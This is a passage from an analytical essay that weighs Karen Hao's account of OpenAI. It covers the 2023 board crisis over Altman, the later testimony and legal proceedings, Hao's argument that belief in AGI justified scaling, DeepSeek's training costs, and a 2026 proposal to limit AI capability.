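In their November 2023 article, Hao and Warzel traced the crisis to the launch of ChatGPT a year earlier. Its success encouraged some employees to release more products and frightened others who feared catastrophe, and the split reached the leadership. The developer Simon Willison (2023) thought the article "strongly supports the theory" that the firing came from a disagreement over speed and safety. This was a natural reading, but Hao was saying that same week that nobody knew why the directors had acted. She and Warzel had good evidence that the two factions existed, but not yet that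 their quarrel had caused the firing.

The 2025 account centres on Altman's conduct and describes a different complaint. If Sutskever objected that Altman was slowing the research down, he cannot have acted simply because OpenAI was moving too fast.

The directors' testimony supports the later version. Toner told the court that they had spoken of "a pattern of behavior, so no one single cause". She said the pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley said the board had "buckets of concerns", including lies and repeated crises, and had heard that others at the company were copying Altman's dishonesty. Shear, whom the same directors had hired, wrote during the crisis that they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

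The directors have a motive to say that Altman lied, because dishonesty is easier to defend in public as a reason for firing him than a theory about the end of the world. But Sutskever made the same charge in memos he compiled before anyone had to defend the decision. Murati makes it too, although she had helped refuse chips to Sutskever's Superalignment team and wanted Altman to stay.

Altman rejected this portrayal when he testified. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said, and he denied having tried to deceive the board. His denial deserves some weight on the question of intent, because nearly all the episodes involve something he said or left out, and a busy executive can mislead people through carelessness. But carelessness is a less convincing explanation for so many misstatements when several of them would have helped him get his way.

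Beliefs about AGI still help explain the firing, though less than Hao and Warzel first suggested. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing just when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher". Directors of an ordinary software company can put up with a chief executive who is not fully honest. Waiting is much riskier for directors who expect their company to build a machine more capable than any person, and who depend on the chief executive to learn what it can do. Sutskever made the same point in his remark about the finger on the button.

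### The case for a coup

Altman's allies say instead that effective altruists used their seats on the board to seize a company they feared. McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." Hagey reports that the investor Peter Thiel had warned Altman shortly before the firing about effective altruism's influence over OpenAI's staff.

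Some facts support them. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, and McCauley had served on the board of one of its British charities. Three directors left during 2023, shrinking the board from nine to six, and Sutskever said in his deposition that he had been waiting for a majority that was not obviously friendly to Altman. A year of preparation, memos sent as disappearing messages and an unannounced video call look much like a plot. Sutskever also confirmed that after the vote the remaining directors met Anthropic to discuss a proposal that it merge with OpenAI and take over OpenAI's leadership. Employees who thought talk of a coup was exaggerated might have changed their minds if they had known about that meeting.

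Altman's allies have a poor case that effective altruism was the reason for the firing. Removing Altman took four of the six votes, and Toner and McCauley had two. They needed D'Angelo, who had no comparable ties to effective altruism, and Sutskever, who had spent most of his career making models more powerful and who told the court he was "not excited" about merging with another company. He and Murati made the most detailed complaints. The merger talks took place after the firing, when the directors were trying to keep the company running, and nobody has produced evidence that they planned the merger beforehand. Altman's allies do have a good case that the directors acted in secret.

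### The review and the verdict

As part of the deal for Altman's return, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, in one of two official proceedings that might have settled the matter. In March 2024 the company published a summary but no full report. WilmerHale's lawyers found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down and that the directors had acted within their authority, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". They also found that the board had not fired him because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

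That last finding is compatible with the episodes involving the Deployment Safety Board. The directors objected that Altman had misinformed them about the reviews, and they could object to that without thinking GPT-4 itself was dangerous. OpenAI later cited the finding against Toner, but it doesn't answer her complaint, which was that the board could not believe Altman. WilmerHale also answered to a committee of the new board, whose members had taken their seats under the deal that brought Altman back. Without the full report, outsiders cannot see how the lawyers weighed the evidence.

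The trial produced far more evidence but ended without a ruling on whether Altman had lied to his directors. In May 2026 the jury decided in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late, and Fortune (2026) reported that the jury did not rule on the merits of his complaint. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to PBS.

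### Why the board could not make it stick

The directors fired Altman because they had lost trust in him, but Hao argues that they had to take him back because others held more power. She told Tech Policy Press that Nadella was "the hidden king in all of this", with a large part of Microsoft's business dependent on OpenAI's models. In court, Nadella described Microsoft's investment in OpenAI more coolly, as a "calculated risk", but by the Monday of the crisis he had given every employee a credible way to leave, with a new job and the computers to do it on. The directors had nothing comparable to offer. Hao also reports that some employees feared losing the chance to sell millions of dollars' worth of shares.

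They also handled a weak position badly. They showed the staff none of their dozens of pages of evidence. They did not win over the senior executives before the vote, and they handed the company to Murati without making sure she would defend the decision. Sutskever testified that he had stayed off the internet for most of that weekend and did not know at first about Microsoft's plan to absorb the staff. He had prepared for a year to remove Altman but seems to have given little thought to how Altman's friends would respond.

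A fuller explanation might have kept enough of the staff for the decision to stand. The signatories complained that they had seen no evidence, and some might have stayed if they had read the memos. But even then, employees with fortunes in unsold shares would have had strong reasons to want Altman back, and Microsoft's offer would still have been open.

Hao says Altman needed well-known and respected people to fill the seats on the new board, according to Reformed Journal's review of her book (2026). Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified that she had worried because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, when OpenAI announced the outcome of the WilmerHale review.

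## Belief in AGI as a justification for scale

Microsoft and OpenAI's staff could undo the board's decision to fire Altman because so much money and talent already depended on the company's growth. In her chapter "A Formula for Empire", Hao explains how OpenAI gathered both. In a passage quoted on the blog I'd Rather Be Writing, she grants that its mission of building AGI for everyone's good was perhaps sincere at first. She thinks it then became an unusually effective way to accumulate resources and power.

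### The formula

The three parts of Hao's formula are talent, resources and vagueness. OpenAI needed help attracting talent because it started after Google had already hired many of the leading researchers. Hao told Democracy Now! that Altman could not compete on capital, so he chose a nonprofit with a compelling mission to win over recruits and the public. IE University's *How AI Companies Became Empires* describes the same choice to compete on mission instead of salaries.

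She also cites a 2013 remark from Altman's blog. In the book's wording, reproduced in Goodreads' *Empire of AI Quotes*, he wrote that the most successful founders are "on a mission to create something closer to a religion" and eventually find that a company is the easiest way to do it. Hao gave Democracy Now! a looser version, that the best way to build a religion is to build a company, which sounds more like a plan. Altman was describing founders in general, two years before OpenAI existed.

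The mission also helps OpenAI get money, data centres and political support. According to one summary of Hao's chapter, this works because faster development seems necessary for both progress and national survival. Another summary of Hao's book puts more weight on the threat from competitors, which justifies hoarding capital. The two versions are compatible, because a rival makes progress urgent.

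Hao considers vagueness the most consequential ingredient. Whoever runs OpenAI can reinterpret the mission as circumstances change, much as Napoleon did with the motto of the French Revolution. Her evidence is a list of what the mission has meant over the years:

| Year | What the mission meant, by Hao's account |
|---|---|
| 2015 | A nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" that would open-source its research |
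| 2016 | Sharing the fruits of AI once it existed, though Sutskever told his co-founders it was "totally OK to not share the science" |
| 2018–2019 | A capped-profit company that could "marshal substantial resources" and avoid a race with no time for safety |
| 2020 | Giving outsiders access to a model through an API, an interface for their software, and keeping the model itself private |
| 2022 | "Iterative deployment", and releasing ChatGPT as fast as possible |
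| 2024 | Putting capable AI tools in people's hands free or at a low price |

The 2016 entry is the most damaging, because Sutskever wrote it privately while OpenAI was recruiting people with a promise of openness. Some later entries look more like changes of method. A hospital charity that starts charging fees to pay for scanners may still have the same purpose. But a hospital can count the patients it cures, while OpenAI never defined the benefit to humanity precisely enough for anyone to show that a change had betrayed it. *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI, AGI evangelists* (Bellan, 2025) reports that two former OpenAI safety researchers told TechCrunch they feared the company had begun to treat people's enjoyment of ChatGPT as proof that it was benefiting humanity.

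Hao argues that the description of AGI also depends on the audience. Altman wrote publicly in September 2024 of "massive prosperity", a repaired climate and a space colony. According to Johnson's account of the book in I'd Rather Be Writing, he emphasized different things to the Senate: existential danger and what might happen if an authoritarian state such as China developed AGI first. The two descriptions are compatible, since one technology could bring both prosperity and danger.

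The Microsoft contract is a better example. Under one clause, Microsoft would stop receiving OpenAI's most important intellectual property once OpenAI reached "sufficient AGI". When the companies renegotiated, Altman suggested that AGI was a continuum with no clean threshold. He may well be right about the technology, but the clause has little force without a clear threshold.

### Why fear can serve expansion

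Hao sees the same wish to control AGI in Doomers as in Boomers. Doomers believe that somebody will build AGI whatever anyone else does, and that the result could be catastrophic if a careless company or a hostile government gets there first. They conclude that careful people should get there first, and that to do so they need at least as many chips as their rivals.

OpenAI's history fits this reasoning well, because people worried about AI repeatedly created new laboratories that needed compute. Musk helped to found the company partly because he feared what Google would do with DeepMind, the AI laboratory it had bought. The Amodeis thought OpenAI took the danger too lightly and founded Anthropic, and Sutskever later founded Safe Superintelligence.

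But the argument works only if somebody is bound to build AGI anyway. Someone who is just as frightened but thinks governments could prevent it can demand a halt instead, and *Gods and Demons* describes people in the safety movement who wanted one. The movement had a term, "acceleration risk", for the danger of setting off a race between companies or countries. Hao's point applies to people who feared AGI and had given up on stopping it, including many founders of AI companies.

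### The comparison with colonial missions

Hao compares this use of the mission with the way European empires used Christianity and the promise of civilisation. She told Scientific American that colonialism fused capitalism and ideology. The ideology made taking other people's land and labour look like a service to them. She argues that a promise to benefit everyone similarly makes it easier to take artists' work or a town's water.

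Hao admits she finds it "really hard to figure out" whether Altman believes in AGI or has found it politically useful to invoke other people's belief. Her argument can hold either way, as the colonial comparison shows. Many missionaries sincerely wanted to save souls, but that did not protect the people whose land the empire took. Similarly, OpenAI's mission could serve as cover even if Altman sincerely believes in it.

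The comparison is much weaker as a description of OpenAI's power. Johnson notes that Hao's only specific parallel is with the British East India Company, a trading company that came to rule territory, and that AI companies have no armies and must obey a country's laws. An unsigned review of Hao's book adds that customers can switch to a competitor. Hao told Bellan that OpenAI and its peers had "already grown more powerful than pretty much any nation state". Yet when Altman stood beside President Trump in January 2025 to announce Stargate, a $500 billion plan for American data centres, Altman said "we wouldn't be able to do this without you". He may have been flattering Trump, but he would not have needed to if OpenAI were more powerful than the state.

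Hao argues that OpenAI uses its mission to justify its scale, that belief in AGI drove the scaling, and that AGI has no scientific basis. These claims call for different evidence, and a reader can accept any one of them and reject the others.

### Does OpenAI use the mission to justify scale?

OpenAI's statements support this claim. At the Stargate announcement, Altman said the project was needed "for AGI to get built here". In late 2024, OpenAI announced that it would become a public benefit corporation, saying the change would help it raise resources for its mission. Through OpenAI for Countries, its programme for building data centres abroad, it promises "democratic AI rails" as an alternative to Chinese technology.

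OpenAI needs a large justification because its plans are so expensive. Altman has said he wants the company to have 250 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2033, at an estimated cost of about $10 trillion. New York City uses 5.5 gigawatts on average, so the plan would take about 45 times as much power as the city. Investors might finance a good office assistant, but they are unlikely to do so on this scale.

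None of this shows the justification is false. If AGI could bring what Altman promises, that would be a good reason to spend a great deal. Hao's evidence shows how OpenAI argues for expansion, but the merits of the argument depend on whether AGI is feasible and who would benefit from it.

### Did belief cause the scaling?

Belief probably mattered most at the beginning. In 2015 most serious researchers considered AGI remote or faintly embarrassing, and OpenAI had no product to sell. Hao told Bellan that the company then defined its quest as a winner-take-all race, which put speed ahead of efficiency, safety and exploratory research. Better algorithms could have reduced the need for data and chips, but finding them would have taken time. Instead, OpenAI did "the intellectually cheap thing" and applied more data and chips to existing techniques.

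This explains why OpenAI moved before others did. It explains less about why the company kept going, because the better results from larger models were also a reason to continue. Hao writes in her prologue that GPT-4 was, by one measure, reportedly over fifteen thousand times larger than GPT-1, and it could do far more. OpenAI's researchers had also measured scaling laws that gave the company a reason to expect further gains. The results of scaling produced some of the belief too, since *Gods and Demons* reports that the leap from GPT-2 to GPT-3 persuaded more people that rogue AI was an urgent problem.

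After ChatGPT, competition alone was probably enough reason to scale up. Hao reports that Baidu, the Chinese search company, made employees working on drug discovery give up their chips so that it could build a rival chatbot. In 2025 Meta planned to spend up to $72 billion on AI infrastructure, and Google expected capital spending of up to $85 billion, most of it on AI and cloud computing. Both had profitable businesses to defend. Some of their executives also believed in AGI, but a company that fears losing customers will buy chips even without that belief.

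Hao argues in her fourth chapter that neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, beat symbolic AI, which relies on explicit rules, partly because they offered companies a shorter and more predictable path to profit. Neon Vagabond's *Empires of AI by Karen Hao thoughts* quotes the chapter at length and calls this argument "incredibly disingenuous". The blogger replies that neural networks won because they worked, whereas nobody knew how to write down all the rules. One of Hao's own examples supports the blogger, because it describes a failure that would have disappointed a university as well as a company. IBM spent more than $4 billion trying to turn its Watson system into a medical product, without a usable result, and then sold the business for about a quarter of that.

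Hao's best evidence for the power of belief comes from late 2024. According to the summary of her last chapters, OpenAI's next large model, Orion, fell short of expectations, which suggested that adding compute brought smaller gains. Investors still gave OpenAI a record sum, but they could demand their money back if it did not become a for-profit company within two years. Investors who set that condition may believe in AGI, but they also expect an ordinary return.

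Hao is right that heavy spending on one method leaves the others short of money, so that method's success cannot prove that no alternative would have worked. Nobody can rerun the decade with the money spread more widely to find out. But her argument shows only that an alternative might have worked. She needs an example to show that OpenAI could have done as well with much less.

### DeepSeek and the price of a model

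Her example is DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that grew out of the investment fund High-Flyer. American export controls limited its access to the best chips, and in early 2025 its models alarmed investors by performing close to leading American ones. Hao told Democracy Now! that DeepSeek had matched American companies with computing resources "two orders of magnitude" smaller, or about a hundredth as large. Training had cost around $6 million, and she concluded that Silicon Valley was making a "totally false" claim when it said scale was the only path.

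The $6 million covers less than Hao's comparison suggests. In their technical report on the V3 model (December 2024), DeepSeek's engineers multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. They noted that this excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excludes the price of buying the chips. Hao compared the figure with spending of hundreds of millions of dollars or more, but a fair comparison would use the cost of the final training run for an American model.

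Dario Amodei gave one such cost in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), writing that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a few tens of millions of dollars. If that means $30 million, DeepSeek's advantage was about fivefold. Amodei had reasons to play down the gap, since he was defending a competitor of DeepSeek and arguing for tighter export controls, but even a fivefold saving would be impressive.

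DeepSeek also worked at a large scale. Its V3 model has 671 billion parameters, nearly four times as many as GPT-3, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Hao says DeepSeek combined techniques that other researchers had already published, and many of those researchers had learned what worked from expensive experiments. The case shows that American companies could have been more efficient, but not that they could have reached the same point first without large models.

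In a later interview, summarised in The Indie Feed's *The Rise of the AI Empire* (2026), Hao still maintained that research shows companies could develop the same capabilities without the harm. But cheaper training did not lead companies to buy fewer chips. They could use the savings to train a better model, and a company racing its competitors has every reason to do so.

### Does AGI have a scientific basis?

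Hao told Democracy Now! that there was "no scientific evidence that we can actually develop AGI", and that confidence in its arrival was therefore pure belief. Part of her case is that scientists do not agree on what intelligence is, so nobody can say when a machine has it. The Neon Vagabond blogger answers that engineers don't need to settle this, because they can test whether a system does particular tasks as well as a person. OpenAI's definition allows this kind of test because it refers to economically valuable work. It is vague about which work counts and who decides, but a given machine could still fail to meet it.

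She also relies on expert opinion. She told Scientific American that roughly 75% of long-standing AI researchers "not in the pocket of industry" did not think we were on the path to AGI. She did not name the survey, but the figure almost certainly comes from *Future of AI Research*, a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). About 67% of the survey's 475 respondents were in academia, but about 19% were in corporate research and about a fifth of all respondents were students, so Hao's description of them is inaccurate.

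The survey question was also narrower than Hao implied. Landymore reported in *Tip the Scales* that it asked whether "scaling up" current approaches could achieve AGI, and that 76% of respondents thought success "unlikely" or "very unlikely". A researcher who expects AGI in ten years, but thinks it requires one more big idea, could have given that answer. The survey supports Hao's attack on scaling as a strategy much better than it supports her claim that AGI is a matter of faith.

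The survey is also from March 2025, and the evidence has changed a great deal since then. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

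This answers one of the doubts in Hao's book. She warned that models with high test scores "may just be reciting the answers", because companies did not let outsiders check whether the answers were in the training data. That was a reasonable suspicion about GPT-4's results on school examinations, but Claude could not have recited a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had one.

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis does not establish that AGI exists. OpenAI's definition requires high autonomy, and Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", a remark that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Anthropic did report in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that a Claude model had found the core of a new algorithm for a famous logic problem with no human input. But mathematics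 is a small part of the economy, and a computer can check its answers, which is not true of most office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

The proof doesn't vindicate scaling on its own either, since we can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better methods. But it does make the claim of "no scientific evidence" untenable. People who expect AGI and those who doubt it disagree about evidence. The first group can now point to machines that do some of the hardest intellectual work there is, and the second can point to Epoch AI's results.

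### What Hao rejects

Hao's reviewers had complained about this part of the book before the 2026 results. Johnson has the impression that she does not take AGI seriously, though he concedes that she never explicitly rules out the technology's transformative potential. He adds that Altman is hardly alone in redefining AI, because everyone has trouble predicting it. The unsigned review is harsher and objects that a race to control superintelligence looks different if superintelligence is really coming.

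Hao replies that she is criticising one way of developing AI. In the epilogue she rejects the idea that broad benefit requires people to give up their privacy, agency and work to "an ultimately imperial centralization project". She offers Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand, as an alternative. With its community's consent, the station used about 300 hours of donated recordings to build a speech-recognition tool. She also praises AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Center for Digital Action likewise reads her as criticising Silicon Valley's vision rather than AI itself.

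This answers people who think she is against AI, but the reviewers had asked about AGI. Her position on AGI is fairly plain. She calls it "largely rhetorical" in the prologue, and she told Scientific American that she does not believe AI will develop agency of its own. Te Hiku's tool shows that a community can build something useful without a giant data centre, but not that anyone could build a general system that way, and Hao does not want one.

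Hao's political argument works whether or not AGI is possible. If OpenAI is chasing something impossible, it is wasting enormous resources, but if it succeeds, a few executives will control a technology that could do most people's jobs, and the question of who gave them that right becomes more urgent. Hao treats AGI mainly as a story told to investors, and so passes over the stronger version of her case.

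### A proposal to limit capability

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

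Hao's formula seems to predict the opposite, since leaders who use the mission to remove obstacles to growth should not be asking for new ones. In their statement, OpenAI's leaders also drop the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable, which is what makes fear of it useful to an expanding company. Anyone who would rather never build it must think it can be avoided. OpenAI had also shelved a model planned for October because it fell short in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), so it has shown some willingness to hold back a product over safety concerns.

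Other features fit her thesis well. The limits would rest on an agreement between AI companies, which would leave the decision with the people she thinks should not have it. The limits could also prove as flexible as the mission has been. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

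A limit on capability would also not address most of Hao's complaints. OpenAI could stay below it and still build data centres in dry regions, use artists' work without permission and pay data workers poorly. The proposal would count against her thesis if a limit stopped OpenAI from training or selling a model it badly wanted, and OpenAI did not change the limit.
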